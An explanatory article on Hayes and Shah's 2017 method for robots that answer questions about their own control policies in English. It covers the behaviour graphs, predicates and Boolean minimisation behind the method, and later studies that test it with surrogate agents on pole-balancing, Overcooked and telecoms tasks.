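# Hayes and Shah's 2017 paper on robots that explain their own control policies

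## The problem the paper set out to solve

Autonomous policy explanation lets a robot answer questions about its own behaviour in ordinary English: when it takes a given action, what it does in a given situation, and why it did not do what a person expected. Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah, then both in MIT's Interactive Robotics Group, presented the method in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* at the ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction in March 2017.

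Hayes and Shah claim that their system can answer both general questions ("when do you inspect parts?") and targeted ones ("why didn't you inspect that part?"), whatever kind of program controls the robot. They demonstrated it on a program of hand-written rules and on two kinds of program that had learned by trial and error. They also claim that the answers help non-experts work out what has gone wrong. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), Terra, Ahmed and colleagues shorten the method's name to APE and describe it as suitable for people who are not AI experts because its output is natural language.

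Hayes and Shah wanted to improve teamwork between people and robots. Two people who share a workbench each need to know roughly what the other is about to do, and they ask when they don't know. Hayes and Shah point out that a person and a robot are unlikely to have a common language for intentions, plans or reasons. The person therefore has to guess what the robot will do by watching it, and sometimes guesses wrong.

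### Controllers, states and policies

One example in the paper is a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt. A program called the controller determines what the robot does from moment to moment. It might read variables for whether the stock feed that supplies the parts is on, whether the camera detects a part, where the arm is, and whether the gripper is holding anything. The state is the values of these variables at one moment. The actions are what the controller can make the robot do, such as move the arm, pick up a part, inspect it or wait.

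The number of possible states grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables already give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and a variable that can take any value within a range, such as the arm's position, makes the number practically unlimited.

A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Researchers usually write it π, so π(s) = a means "in state s, take action a". (Some policies instead give each action a probability.) *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) gives the example of a robot vacuum whose policy includes reversing when it meets stairs. Every controller has a policy, even if its programmer doesn't know the term. For example, a programmer who writes "if the feed is on and the camera detects a part, inspect it" has written part of a policy.

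The policy describes only what the robot does. To describe what happens after the robot acts, researchers use a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for each current state and action. For example, picking up a part might leave the robot holding it 95% of the time and leave the part on the floor the other 5%. The rewards are numbers that score the immediate result, such as 10 points for an inspected part and minus 5 for a dropped one. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

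With rewards in place, nobody has to write the policy by hand. In reinforcement learning a program tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy so as to collect more reward over time. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out a standard version, Q-learning. The program keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After every step it revises the estimate:

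Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones, and the learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate. Suppose the estimate for inspecting a part in some state is 2. The robot inspects the part, earns 10 points, and reaches a state where the highest estimate for any action is 4. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 2 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 4 − 2) = 7.8. After many thousands of these updates, the policy is to take the action with the highest estimate.

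The estimates can be stored in a table with a row for each state and a column for each action if there are few states. With very many states, a table becomes impractical and a neural network replaces it. The network is a large formula that takes in a state and outputs an estimate for every action, using thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Using a neural network in this way is called deep reinforcement learning. Hayes and Shah tested their system on both the table and the network.

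### Why a co-worker cannot just read the code

A worker at the belt sees the robot let a part go by and wants to know why. If the controller consists of hand-written rules, a programmer could in principle find the rule about inspection, but it may be one of hundreds and depend on variables set in distant parts of the program.

In a table, the robot inspects in the rows where the number in the "inspect" column is the highest. The table doesn't state a general rule for when this happens, so the worker would have to find the pattern by going through all 1,024 rows. A network is even harder to understand. Its code amounts to a short loop that feeds in the state, computes the outputs and takes the largest. The same loop could run a robot that folds towels, because everything specific to inspecting parts is in the weights.

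Hayes and Shah argue that even people who can inspect the control code are not guaranteed to learn anything meaningful from it, particularly when statistical methods produced the policy. They also may not be able to find the behaviour that matters to their own work efficiently. More recently, Terra and colleagues, several of whom work at the telecoms company Ericsson, started from the same black-box problem in industrial systems.

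Many beginners struggle to debug even ordinary code. Hayes and Shah cite a 2008 study of novice Java programmers by Fitzgerald and colleagues for repair rates of only 50% at best. That looks too low for the study as a whole. Its 21 students found 70% of the bugs and fixed 97% of the ones they found, which comes to about 68% overall. Gale and Sentance (2025), in *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students' Debugging Behaviour in Python*, count the same study among those that report high rates of finding and fixing errors.

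Hayes and Shah's argument doesn't need the figure, though. As Gale and Sentance note, the students in these studies were motivated and already had some experience, which a production-line worker may well lack. Their own subjects, 73 school pupils nearly all aged 12 to 14, were closer to beginners and had been learning Python for up to a year. Most could partly locate the errors in short programs but often failed to fix them, and some added new ones. The 2008 numbers also support Hayes and Shah's argument better than the figure they took from the study. Those older students had trouble finding faults but almost none fixing them, and a plain description of the robot's behaviour could help people find faults.

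### What earlier systems explained

Researchers had been generating explanations from MDPs for about a decade. *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) concerns a training system for power-plant operators, who must absorb a lot of information quickly in an emergency. (In a factored MDP, a set of variables describes each state, as with the conveyor robot.) The system recommended actions using an MDP that the team had already solved, and trainees needed to know the reasons for those actions.

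The team noticed that a human expert always started an explanation from the variable that mattered most at that moment, and tried two rules for finding it automatically. The first changes each variable in turn, holds the others fixed, and picks the variable whose change affects expected reward the most. The second picks the variable whose change would most often alter the recommended action. On 30 sample states, the results generally agreed with the expert's choices, and the reward-based rule did somewhat better because its results were more specific.

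A companion paper by the same group, *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, described a typical case in which the operator should close the feed-water valve, and the relevant variable is generation because the plant is producing no power. It also reported an experiment in which ten people trained on a simulator, some with explanations and some without. Those who had received explanations did significantly better afterwards in similar situations without help. The sample was very small, and a human expert had written the explanations by hand. The group wanted to automate this writing because it was expensive.

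Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, looked for the shortest explanation that would prove to a user that the recommended action is the best one. Their program fills in sentence templates that state roughly how many times an action is likely to lead to an outcome. Each filled template accounts for a share of the expected reward. The program adds up the largest shares, assumes the worst possible reward for everything else, and stops as soon as the total exceeds the expected reward of any other action. The explanation is then sufficient to prove the recommendation, and no shorter one would be.

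The resulting explanations were short. A system that advised University of Waterloo students on their courses needed only one or two templates in every case the team tried. Another, which prompted people with dementia through washing their hands, needed six of a possible nineteen. Khan and colleagues then showed 37 students three course explanations each. In 59% of the 111 responses, the students said they understood the explanation without more information. They disagreed with the recommendation 26 times, and in nine of those cases the explanation changed their minds.

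Both systems justify one recommendation in one state, and both start from a solved MDP with transition probabilities and rewards, which a hand-written controller does not come with. The Waterloo students kept asking instead why the recommended action was better than the one they preferred. Khan and colleagues extended their program to make that comparison, but still for a single state at a time.

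Robots that talked to their human partners also existed. *How Robot Verbal Feedback Can Improve Team Performance in Human-Robot Task Collaborations* (St. Clair and Matarić, 2015) describes a robot that planned what feedback to give while it shared a task with one person. In the paper's user study, the feedback improved both the team's measured performance and the person's opinion of the robot as a teammate, which is decent evidence that this kind of speech is useful. Hayes and Shah, however, class the speech as pre-scripted. A script covers only what its designers foresaw, which may not include a worker's question about a missed part.

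Hayes and Shah saw no existing way to summarise a robot's behaviour over a whole region of states without tailoring the method to one task or one kind of controller. Suppose the conveyor robot inspects whenever the stock feed is on and the camera detects a part, and the other eight of its ten variables make no difference. Then it inspects in 2⁸ = 256 of its 1,024 states. A justification in the style of Elizalde or Khan explains its action in only one of those states. A worker who asks "when do you inspect parts?" wants to know about all 256, and one clause about the feed and the camera can describe them.

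Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers in this field, sorts methods by whether they explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of events, or a single action. Hayes and Shah were moving from explaining single actions towards explaining the whole policy. Saulières also separates methods that depend on a specific type of policy from "model-agnostic" ones, which treat the robot's program as a black box and work from what it does. The 2017 system is model-agnostic because it builds its answers from a record of the controller running, so it can handle a list of rules and a neural network in the same way.

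### What a good answer requires

Hayes and Shah require a summary to be accurate, succinct and legible. An accurate summary of when the robot inspects parts covers the states in which it does so and no others. A succinct one is short enough for a person to take in. A legible one uses terms the listener already understands.

It is easy to make an explanation accurate, short or clear, but hard to make it all three. A printout of all 256 states would be accurate, but no one would read it. "I inspect parts when the feed is on" is short and clear, but it is wrong whenever the feed is on and the camera detects nothing. "Variables 1 and 2 both equal 1" is short and accurate, but it is useless to anyone who doesn't know how the programmer numbered the variables. Nine years later, Terra and colleagues describe the same trade-off, writing that longer explanations capture more detail but may exhaust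 the reader.

Hayes and Shah state the whole task as a function. Its inputs are a question and the robot's control logic, and its output is a reply. They build the function out of four steps, each of which works on the result of the one before:

1. Identify the question.
2. Find the states that it concerns.
3. Summarise those states.
4. Compose the sentence.

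## How the robot turns its behaviour into answers

To let the robot answer questions, Hayes and Shah first record what its controller does as it runs. From this record they build a behaviour model, a graph that links each observed state to the actions the robot took there and the states that followed.

### Recording the controller

In the controller's code, the programmer marks the variables that describe the state and the functions that count as actions. Hayes and Shah do this with Python decorators, which leave the code that picks the action unchanged. A decorator is a short line above a function that makes Python run extra code every time the program calls that function. Here the extra code saves the marked variables just before and just after the call. For example, when the controller calls the function for inspecting a part, this code adds one entry to the log, containing the state before,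 the action "inspect", and the state after.

The rest of the model comes from counting actions and state changes. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), which credits this approach to Hayes and Shah, describes the model as two sets of probabilities: the policy, P(a|s), and the transition probabilities, P(s′|a, s). Suppose the robot was in one state 50 times, inspected the part 45 times and waited 5 times. Then P(inspect|s) = 45/50 = 0.9. If 36 of those 45 inspections led to the same next state, then P(s′|inspect, s) = 36/45 = 0.8 for that next state. Unlike a full MDP, the model has no rewards.

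The graph is also limited to what happened during the recording. If the stock feed never stopped in that time, the graph has no states with the feed off, so there is no data for answering a question about them. Waiting for a real feed to fail could take months, and some faults are dangerous to cause on purpose. A simulator avoids these problems because the programmer can put the controller into a rare state and log what it does.

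Even a lot of simulation may miss some states. In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) rebuilt the method for a program that balances a pole on a moving cart, one of the three tasks in the 2017 paper. They ran each trained program 2,000 times, for 200 steps a run, and some possible states still never came up. They then changed the method to answer questions about an unseen state from a similar state in the record. The changed method always produces an answer, but for an unseen state that answer is a guess.

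### Putting states into words

A recorded state is still a list of values, such as an arm position of 0.42 metres. Hayes and Shah translate these values with what they call communicable predicates. Each is a yes-or-no test on a state, with one phrase for a true result and another for a false one. A test on the feed variable might have the phrases "the stock feed is on" and "the stock feed is off".

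Some predicates, such as whether one object is on top of another, are general enough for almost any robot. Others describe a particular robot (whether its gripper is closed) or a particular job (whether the stock feed is on). Programmers can reuse the general predicates, but they must write the others for each new robot or job.

The system runs all the predicates on a state in a fixed order and writes 1 for true and 0 for false. With ten predicates, every state becomes a string of ten bits, however many variables it has. States that differ only in details that no predicate tests get the same string. Later researchers often build the whole graph from these strings and call it a policy graph.

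The method needs a fair amount of manual work before it can run automatically. Someone has to mark the code, write each test and both of its phrases, give every action a name that a listener will understand, and write the sentence templates.

### Finding the shortest description

Once the states are strings of bits, the system can describe them with a logical formula. It takes one list of strings for the states to describe and another for the states to leave out, and looks for the shortest formula that is true of every string on the first list and false of every string on the second. Hayes and Shah use the Quine-McCluskey algorithm for this, a method from the 1950s that engineers also use to simplify digital circuits.

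In an invented example with three predicates, the robot inspected the part in one of the eight possible combinations of their values and did something else in four. The other three combinations never came up.

| Feed on | Part detected | Part reachable | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | inspected |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | did not inspect |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | did not inspect |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | did not inspect |
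| 0 | 1 | 1 | did not inspect |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | never seen |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | never seen |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | never seen |

The algorithm looks for pairs of strings that differ in only one bit. If the formula may be true of both, that bit makes no difference, so the algorithm replaces it with a dash. It repeats this with the resulting patterns until no more pairs can merge, then picks the smallest set of patterns that covers all the wanted strings.

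The string 111 has three neighbours: 011, 110 and 101. It can't merge with 011 or 110, because the robot did not inspect in those cases. The case 101 never came up, so whether 111 can merge with it depends on how the algorithm treats unseen cases. If they can count as either "yes" or "no", 111 and 101 merge into 1–1, and the shortest formula is "feed on and part reachable". If they count as "no", 111 can't merge and the formula keeps all three conditions.

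Hayes and Shah pass both lists to the minimiser, which suggests that the formula may be either true or false for unseen cases. If those cases counted as "no", the minimiser would need only the list of wanted states. They don't name the software they used, but a Python library by Dick (2008), *Quine-McCluskey two-level logic minimization method*, shows how this can work. It accepts three lists: strings where the formula must be true, strings where it must be false, and strings where it doesn't matter. According to the blog post *Minimizing boolean expressions*, a user can supply two of the lists and let the library infer the third. Anything missing from both of Hayes and Shah's lists would then count as "doesn't matter".

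This choice affects what a worker believes about the robot. "I inspect parts when the feed is on and the part is reachable" is easier to understand than the version with three conditions. But it also covers state 101, where a part is within reach but the camera has missed it. Nobody has seen what the robot does in that state, yet a worker who trusts the sentence will expect it to inspect the part.

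Real records can have far more gaps than this one. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) adapted the method for teams of robots in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and also passed two lists to Quine-McCluskey. In one of their examples, three search-and-rescue robots have six predicates each, which gives 18 bits and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible combinations. The model contains 63 of them. If the formula can be either true or false for the rest, its shortest version depends heavily on combinations that nobody has observed.

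The finished formula is an "or" of "ands", such as "(feed on and part reachable) or (test mode on)". Engineers call this form a sum of products, but Hayes and Shah label it "product-of-sums", the name for an "and" of "ors". The slip doesn't affect the method. To make a sentence, the system replaces every bit in the formula with its phrase, joins the phrases with "and" and "or", and puts the result into a template.

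The computation needed to find the shortest formula grows quickly with the number of predicates. For a single robot with n predicates, Boggess and colleagues give an upper bound proportional to 3ⁿ / ln n, which is roughly 45,000 times higher for twenty predicates than for ten. Hayes later acknowledged the problem in *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching* (2025), where he, Tabrez and Leonard write that exponential memory use and running time limit the 2017 method in the real world.

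The usual solution is an approximate minimiser called ESPRESSO. Such programs don't guarantee the shortest formula, though *Minimizing boolean expressions* notes that their results are usually optimal or close to it. That is good enough for a talking robot, because the formula still fits both lists and, at worst, the sentence is a little longer than necessary.

### The three questions

Hayes and Shah give four algorithms. One is the procedure above, which turns a set of states into a description. Each of the other three handles one type of question, mainly by choosing which states to describe. The system recognises a question by its template and matches the words in the blank to an action or a set of predicates.

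To answer "When do you inspect parts?", the algorithm checks which action the robot took most often in each state of the behaviour model. It lists the states where that action was "inspect" as ones to describe and the rest as ones to leave out. The minimiser then produces a formula, which the template turns into something like "I inspect parts when the stock feed is on and the part is reachable."

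Hayes and Shah's rule classifies a state by the action the robot took most often there, ignoring how often it took other actions. A state where the robot inspected 51 times and waited 49 times counts as an inspecting state, just like one where it inspected every time. Boggess and colleagues instead list a state if the robot ever took the action there, so a state with one inspection and 99 waits would also count. The 2017 rule describes the robot's usual behaviour better, but Boggess and colleagues' rule would be safer for a worker who needs to know whether the arm could ever move in some situation.

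The question "Why didn't you inspect that part?" concerns the state in which the person expected an inspection. The algorithm searches the model for nearby states where "inspect" is the most frequent action, then uses the minimiser to find a formula that is true of the actual state and false of those neighbours. The robot answers with this difference and can add the conditions under which it would have inspected the part.

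Hayes and Shah illustrate this question with a malfunctioning stock feed, and the invented table shows how the robot arrives at its answer. Suppose the belt is carrying parts as usual, but the signal from the feed wrongly reads "off". The camera detects a part within reach, so the state is 011. The nearest state with an inspection is 111, which differs only in the first bit, so the robot answers, "I didn't inspect the part because the stock feed is off." This statement is false, but the worker can see that the feed is running, so she can tell that the signal is wrong without reading any code.

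The search stays near the actual state because close neighbours differ from it in fewer ways, so the algorithm has fewer differences to choose from. Suppose the robot is in state 000 and the algorithm compares it with 111. Any one of the three bits distinguishes them, so "because the feed is off", "because I don't detect a part" and "because the part is out of reach" are equally short, and the worker hears whichever one the minimiser happens to return. If the limit on distance is too strict, however, the algorithm may find no neighbour to compare.

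To answer "What will you do when the stock feed is on?", the algorithm works in the other direction, from states to actions. It turns the words after "when" into predicates, collects all the states that match, and groups them by the action the robot takes most often in each. It can then describe each group separately. In the invented table, three recorded states have the feed on. Suppose the robot inspects the part in one of them and waits in the other two. The answer is then that it inspects the part when the part is reachable and waits when it isn't.

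A broad question like this could match dozens of actions, each with its own long condition, so Hayes and Shah limit the length of answers. This helps the listener but doesn't make a complicated policy any simpler. The 2022 review *Explainability in reinforcement learning* judges the method good for small problems, but says that in larger ones the lists of predicates grow until the explanation stops making sense.

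### How an answer can be wrong

A description is an overstatement if it covers states in which the robot doesn't take the action, and an understatement if it leaves out states in which it does. Shortening a formula by dropping a condition from an "and" makes the description cover more states, so it may become an overstatement, while dropping an alternative from an "or" makes it cover fewer, so it may become an understatement.

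Missing predicates cause both errors, and no minimiser can repair them. Suppose the robot has ten yes-or-no variables and inspects only if the feed is on, the camera detects a part and the gripper is empty. It therefore inspects in 128 of its 1,024 states. Suppose also that the programmer wrote predicates for the feed and the camera but forgot the gripper. The string 11 then stands for 256 states, and the robot inspects in only half of them. The same string appears on both lists, so no formula can separate one list from the other.

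If the program resolves the conflict by counting 11 as "yes", the robot says that it inspects parts when the feed is on and the camera detects one. This description covers the 128 states in which the robot inspects and 128 in which it doesn't. If the program counts 11 as "no", the description leaves out all 128 inspection states, and the robot appears never to inspect anything. How much the overstatement matters depends on how often those extra 128 states come up. If the gripper is full on one visit in a hundred, the worker will rarely notice the error, but she will have no explanation when the gripper is full.

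Climent and colleagues ran into this problem with the pole on the cart. Four of their ten original predicates tested whether the pole was falling or stabilising to the left or right. All four require the pole to be rotating, so a pole that leans but holds still fails them all. It gets the same pole bits whether it leans left or right, although the cart may need to move in opposite directions. The team suspected that the trained program had learned a distinction that their predicates couldn't express. They added two predicates for a leaning but steady pole, which solved the problem. They had noticed it only because they tested the graph by letting it control the cart. It wasn't apparent from the English sentences, and the team concluded that human checking may not be enough for complex systems.

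Some overstatement is useful, though. Tabrez and colleagues imagine a visitor in a burning building who is told that there is a fire near Conference Room 3 but doesn't know where that room is. "The north half of the building is on fire" is less precise and overstates the danger, but it is much more helpful. Their newer algorithm deliberately trades precision for usefulness in this way. It gives each predicate a weight, such as the length of its phrase, and looks for the set with the lowest total weight that covers every state it needs to describe. The set may also cover states on the route the person should take, but only at a large penalty. The 2017 method has no such setting, and its overstatements come from gaps in the record or the vocabulary.

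An accurate answer can also mislead by using the word "because". When the robot says that it didn't inspect the part because the feed is off, it reports a difference between this state and similar states in which it does inspect. The algorithm doesn't examine how the controller chose its action. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* counts it as a disadvantage that the method links predicates to actions without explaining why the robot acted.

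The predicates needn't exist in the robot's code or sensors. Suppose a green lamp lights up whenever the stock feed runs, and the programmer writes a predicate for the lamp but none for the feed. The robot will say that it inspects parts when the green lamp is on, even if the controller has no access to the lamp. That sentence correctly predicts the robot's behaviour until the bulb burns out. The robot will then keep inspecting parts with the lamp off, and a worker who took "when" to mean "because" will look for a fault in the wrong place.

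Khan and colleagues' course-advising system could justify its recommendations because it had access to the rewards. Hayes and Shah's behaviour model doesn't include rewards, so the robot can't say what it gains by inspecting a part, or whether inspecting is a good idea. If a programmer wrote a bad rule, the robot will describe it in the same confident English as a good one.

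## Checking the answers against the robot's behaviour

Hayes and Shah tried their system on three controllers and set its sentences beside descriptions that human experts had written of the same behaviour.

| Task | Controller | Predicates | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering parts on a 4×4 grid | Table, from reinforcement learning | 9 | 512 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Neural network, from reinforcement learning | 10 | 1,024 |
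| Inspecting parts | Hand-written rules | 6 | 64 |

### Generated sentences and expert ones

For the delivery task, Hayes and Shah built the behaviour model from 250 observed actions. Nine predicates allow 512 combinations, so those actions can't have covered more than about half of them, even if no state repeated. But the task is small. If only the robot's square and whether it holds a part mattered, there would be 16 × 2 = 32 states, with an average of about eight recorded actions in each. *Intention-aware policy graphs* cites one of Hayes and Shah's explanations, that the robot moves north when it has the part and is south of a delivery area, which anyone could check against a drawing of the grid.

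In the pole task, the controller pushes the cart left or right at every step to keep a hinged pole upright, so descriptions of when it pushes left and when it pushes right should together cover every state. But some states satisfy neither of the two generated sentences, so at least one of them is incomplete. A reader who compares each sentence only with its expert counterpart could easily miss this.

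The inspection controller is the easiest to judge because a programmer can compare the generated description with the written rules. The expert's description of when the robot inspects includes the condition that it has detected a part, but the generated description leaves that out. The minimiser could probably separate the recorded states without that condition. The shorter description is just as accurate unless the robot sometimes fails to detect a part within reach.

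Hayes and Shah also planted a fault in the inspection task by placing parts where the arm couldn't reach them. When asked "Why didn't you inspect the part?", the robot then answers that the part is out of reach, so a worker knows to move it. However, the fault was a convenient one, because the programmer had already written a predicate for it. If the arm had stopped because of an overheated motor, and no predicate tested the motor, the algorithm would have found no difference to report.

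Hayes and Shah's evaluation had no human participants, so it didn't test their claim that the answers help non-experts. They could have tested this by giving workers a malfunctioning robot and showing only some of them the answers. Even a simpler experiment would have helped, such as the one in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), where people predicted an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation.

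Hayes and Shah also don't score how well the generated sentences agree with the experts' sentences, or report rates of overstatement or understatement. These rates would have been easy to compute, since a program can run each formula over the recorded states and count the errors. They would also have been more informative than the comparison with experts, because an expert can read hand-written rules but has to infer a neural network's policy largely from watching it, so the expert's sentence may be wrong too.

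### Letting the policy graph balance the pole

Climent and colleagues wanted a check that depended less on experts and a measure of how much a trained network's occasional wrong actions matter, which Hayes and Shah had mentioned but not measured. They trained their own networks to balance the pole and chose their own thresholds for the predicates, so their results apply to a reconstruction of the 2017 case, not to the original controller.

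Hayes and Shah then built a surrogate agent, a program that acts only on what the policy graph contains. At each step it converts the state into predicates, looks up the action that the trained network took most often in that state, and takes it. If the predicates leave out something that the network depends on, the pole should fall.

With the original ten predicates, the pole fell or the cart left the track in a high percentage of runs. Hayes and Shah added two predicates for a leaning but steady pole and tested the expanded set on 105 networks, 15 for each of seven training lengths between 10,000 and 70,000 steps. A run succeeded if the pole stayed up for 200 steps.

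| What chose the actions | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 78.65% |
| Policy graph | 78.16% |
| Network or graph, picked at random at each step | 72.95% |
| Network or a random action, picked at random at each step | 5.54% |
| Random actions only | 0% |

The two mixed controllers are the best part of the design. Replacing about half of the network's actions with random ones ruins its performance, so a controller can't make many mistakes and still do well at this task. But replacing about half with the graph's actions lowers performance by less than six percentage points. The graph's choices are therefore compatible with the network's most of the time, even where they differ.

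The near tie between the network and the graph is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures are averages over networks of very different quality. For networks with 10,000 to 40,000 steps of training, the surrogates succeeded in more than 80% of runs and the networks in fewer than 80%. Since the overall averages are almost equal, the surrogates must have done worse than the networks at the longer training lengths. A surrogate that outperforms the original isn't a faithful copy of it. *Intention-aware policy graphs*, by an overlapping team, proposes measuring the gap

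ΔR = (expected reward of the original) − (expected reward of the surrogate)

and warns that a negative gap could mean that the graph has captured a different policy.

Single runs show the difference more clearly. Climent and colleagues started every controller from the same set of random situations and compared how far the cart and pole moved. On a scale where 1 means two controllers rank the runs identically and 0 means no relationship, the network and the graph scored only 0.26 for the cart and 0.55 for the pole. The graph also had a cluster of failures between about steps 25 and 50, which the team attributed to the simplified states. They concluded that the method gives a rough account of the network's general strategy but might not explain every instance precisely. This is a serious limitation for a worker who asks about a particular part on the belt.

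*Policy graphs in action*, by Alvarez-Napagao, Tormos and colleagues, presents the resemblance between surrogates and originals as a way to validate the explanations. The resemblance validates the graph behind the explanations but not the sentences, because the surrogate looks up the full string of bits without using a minimiser or English phrases.

The printed definitions of Climent and colleagues' two new predicates show what such a test can miss. A pole counts as falling left when its angle is negative, but as stuck on the left when its angle is positive. This may be a misprint. If the code has the same reversal, though, the surrogate will balance the pole equally well, because it only needs to tell the two cases apart. Meanwhile, the English answer will state that the pole leans left when it leans right. (Taken literally, the definitions also require the pole's rotation speed to be exactly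 zero, which almost never happens in a simulator, so the code presumably allowed some tolerance.)

### Two cooks in a kitchen

Domènech i Vila and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, moved on from the cart, which has only four variables, to Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents share a kitchen and cook and deliver onion soup. They trained agents for five kitchen layouts and described each state with ten predicates. Unlike Hayes and Shah's predicates, these can have several values. Two give what each agent is holding (five options each), one gives the state of the pot (four), six give the next move towards each type of object (six each), and one gives the partner's direction (eight). Together they allow 5 × 5 × 4 × 6⁶ × 8 = 37,324,800 combinations.

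The team built each graph from 1,500 games. If these lasted 400 steps each, as the training games did, they gave 600,000 steps, which could cover at most 1.6% of the combinations. Many of the others may be impossible, but the surrogates still reached states that the graph didn't contain. When that happened, they used a recorded state that differed in only one predicate, or acted at random if there wasn't one.

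Domènech i Vila and colleagues compared two types of surrogate on 500 random seeds. In each state, the greedy type always takes the action the original agent took most often, while the stochastic type picks actions with the same frequencies as the original. If the original moved left 80% of the time in a given state and waited 20%, the greedy surrogate always moves left there and the stochastic one waits on about one visit in five.

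In two of the kitchens, the greedy surrogates consistently scored higher than the original agents. In another, where agents have to avoid blocking each other, the greedy surrogates couldn't function, while the stochastic ones scored almost as well as the originals. This is probably because two agents that meet in a narrow passage and always take their usual action will keep walking into each other. An agent that occasionally does something else eventually gets out of the way.

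In their 2017 method, Hayes and Shah also describe each state by its most frequent action, so their sentences correspond to the greedy surrogate, which was less reliable than the stochastic graph. Domènech i Vila and colleagues recommend the stochastic graph for explanations, but sentences based on it would be longer because they would need to include frequencies, as in "I usually move left here, but I wait about a fifth of the time".

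The team also varied how much information about the partner the predicates included. In most kitchens the surrogates managed without it. In one kitchen, each agent can reach only some of the things it needs, so the two must pass items over a counter. There the surrogates did well only with the predicate for the partner's direction. But the smallest set of predicates gave the best statistical fit to the original agents' games, because a graph with fewer states leaves less to predict. Someone who chose predicates by that fit alone would have left out the one the surrogates needed in this kitchen.

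The answers were less successful. For "When do you take this action?", the team's algorithm listed complete states, and they suggested that future work could find the few predicates that mattered. In one example, they asked why an agent holding a dish didn't move up. The algorithm returned nearby states in which it does move up, including one where the nearest soup was above it. The team could guess at a strategy behind this, but they also considered that the agent might have made a poor choice. They admit that some answers are hard to interpret and that this output is "arguably not an explanation", though it could help someone produce one.

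### Turning sentences back into rules

Terra and colleagues tested the content of the descriptions more directly by turning each one back into a rule that predicts an action whenever its condition holds. If the conditions for several actions hold at once, the program chooses between them using how often each condition and action occurred together. The team then counted how often the predictions matched the agent's actions over about 10,000 recorded steps.

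They applied this to their version of the 2017 method in four tasks. In a telecoms simulation, where the agent tilts mobile-phone antennas up or down by one degree or leaves them alone, the rules predicted 72.0% of the actions. In a spacecraft-landing game, the rules predicted only 42.8%, although the average explanation there had 57 conditions. The team built and tested the rules on the same recorded steps, so these figures probably overstate the method's accuracy.

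In the other two tasks, one of which was balancing the pole, the method produced no explanation. This is surprising because Hayes and Shah had obtained explanations for the pole task, as had Climent and colleagues. The difference seems to come from two choices by Terra and colleagues. They gave each of the four variables a single predicate, "high" or "low", which allows only 16 combinations. They also described every state in which the agent had ever taken an action, as Boggess and colleagues do. All 16 combinations appeared on the list for at least one of the actions, so the answer to "When do you push left?" could be "always". Under Hayes and Shah's most-frequent-action rule, an occasional push the other way wouldn't have put a combination on both lists. The failure is therefore better evidence against coarse predicates than against the 2017 method.

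Terra and colleagues also let the rules control the agents, as Climent and colleagues had done with a graph. In the telecoms task, the rules from the 2017 method earned 95% of the trained agent's reward but matched only 72% of its actions. A version of the team's own summariser matched 80% of the actions but earned only 91% of the reward. A high reward therefore doesn't show that a description is accurate. Many of the antenna agent's choices apparently make little difference to the result, so a program can choose differently and still do well. A person working next to a robot arm needs to know which way it will move, so agreement on actions is the better measure for that purpose.

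### Choosing the predicates

With the same high-or-low predicates, Terra and colleagues' summariser and the 2017 method predicted almost equally well, with accuracies of 72.6% and 72.0% for the antennas and 41.4% and 42.8% for the spacecraft. Changing the predicates made a much larger difference. When the team moved the boundary between "low" and "high" from each variable's median to where the agent's actions tended to change, their summariser's accuracy rose from 67.1% to 78.2% for the antennas and from 33.8% to 49.0% for the spacecraft. Using five levels, such as "very low" to "very high", instead of two raised average accuracy over the four tasks from 74.7% to 80.2%, but lengthened the average explanation from about 15 conditions to 20.

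Boundaries chosen automatically can conflict with what the listener means by a word. In Terra and colleagues' example, a radio engineer calls signal quality "high" when it is above 13 decibels, but the agent's actions separate more cleanly at 10. An explanation that uses 10 as the boundary predicts the agent's actions better, but the engineer will misunderstand "high" unless the explanation includes the number.

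One way to find missing predicates before writing any sentences is to measure how uncertain the action remains once the predicates are known. *Intention-aware policy graphs* uses entropy for this:

H(s) = −Σ P(a|s) log₂ P(a|s)

The sum runs over the actions a, and the result is in bits. If the conveyor robot inspects on half of its visits to a state and waits on the other half, the entropy is 1 bit. If a new predicate for the gripper separates the two cases completely, the entropy falls to 0.

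The average entropy can be low even when the predicates miss an important distinction, as a toy example from the same paper shows. An agent at a traffic light earns a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. The light is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. On yellow the agent always goes left, and on red it picks at random among the three harmless directions. These random choices contribute 0.45 × log₂ 3 = 0.71 bits to the average entropy. If the predicates can't distinguish green from yellow, the average rises by only 0.24 bits. But the most frequent action in the merged state is "left", so a greedy surrogate never goes up and never earns a reward.

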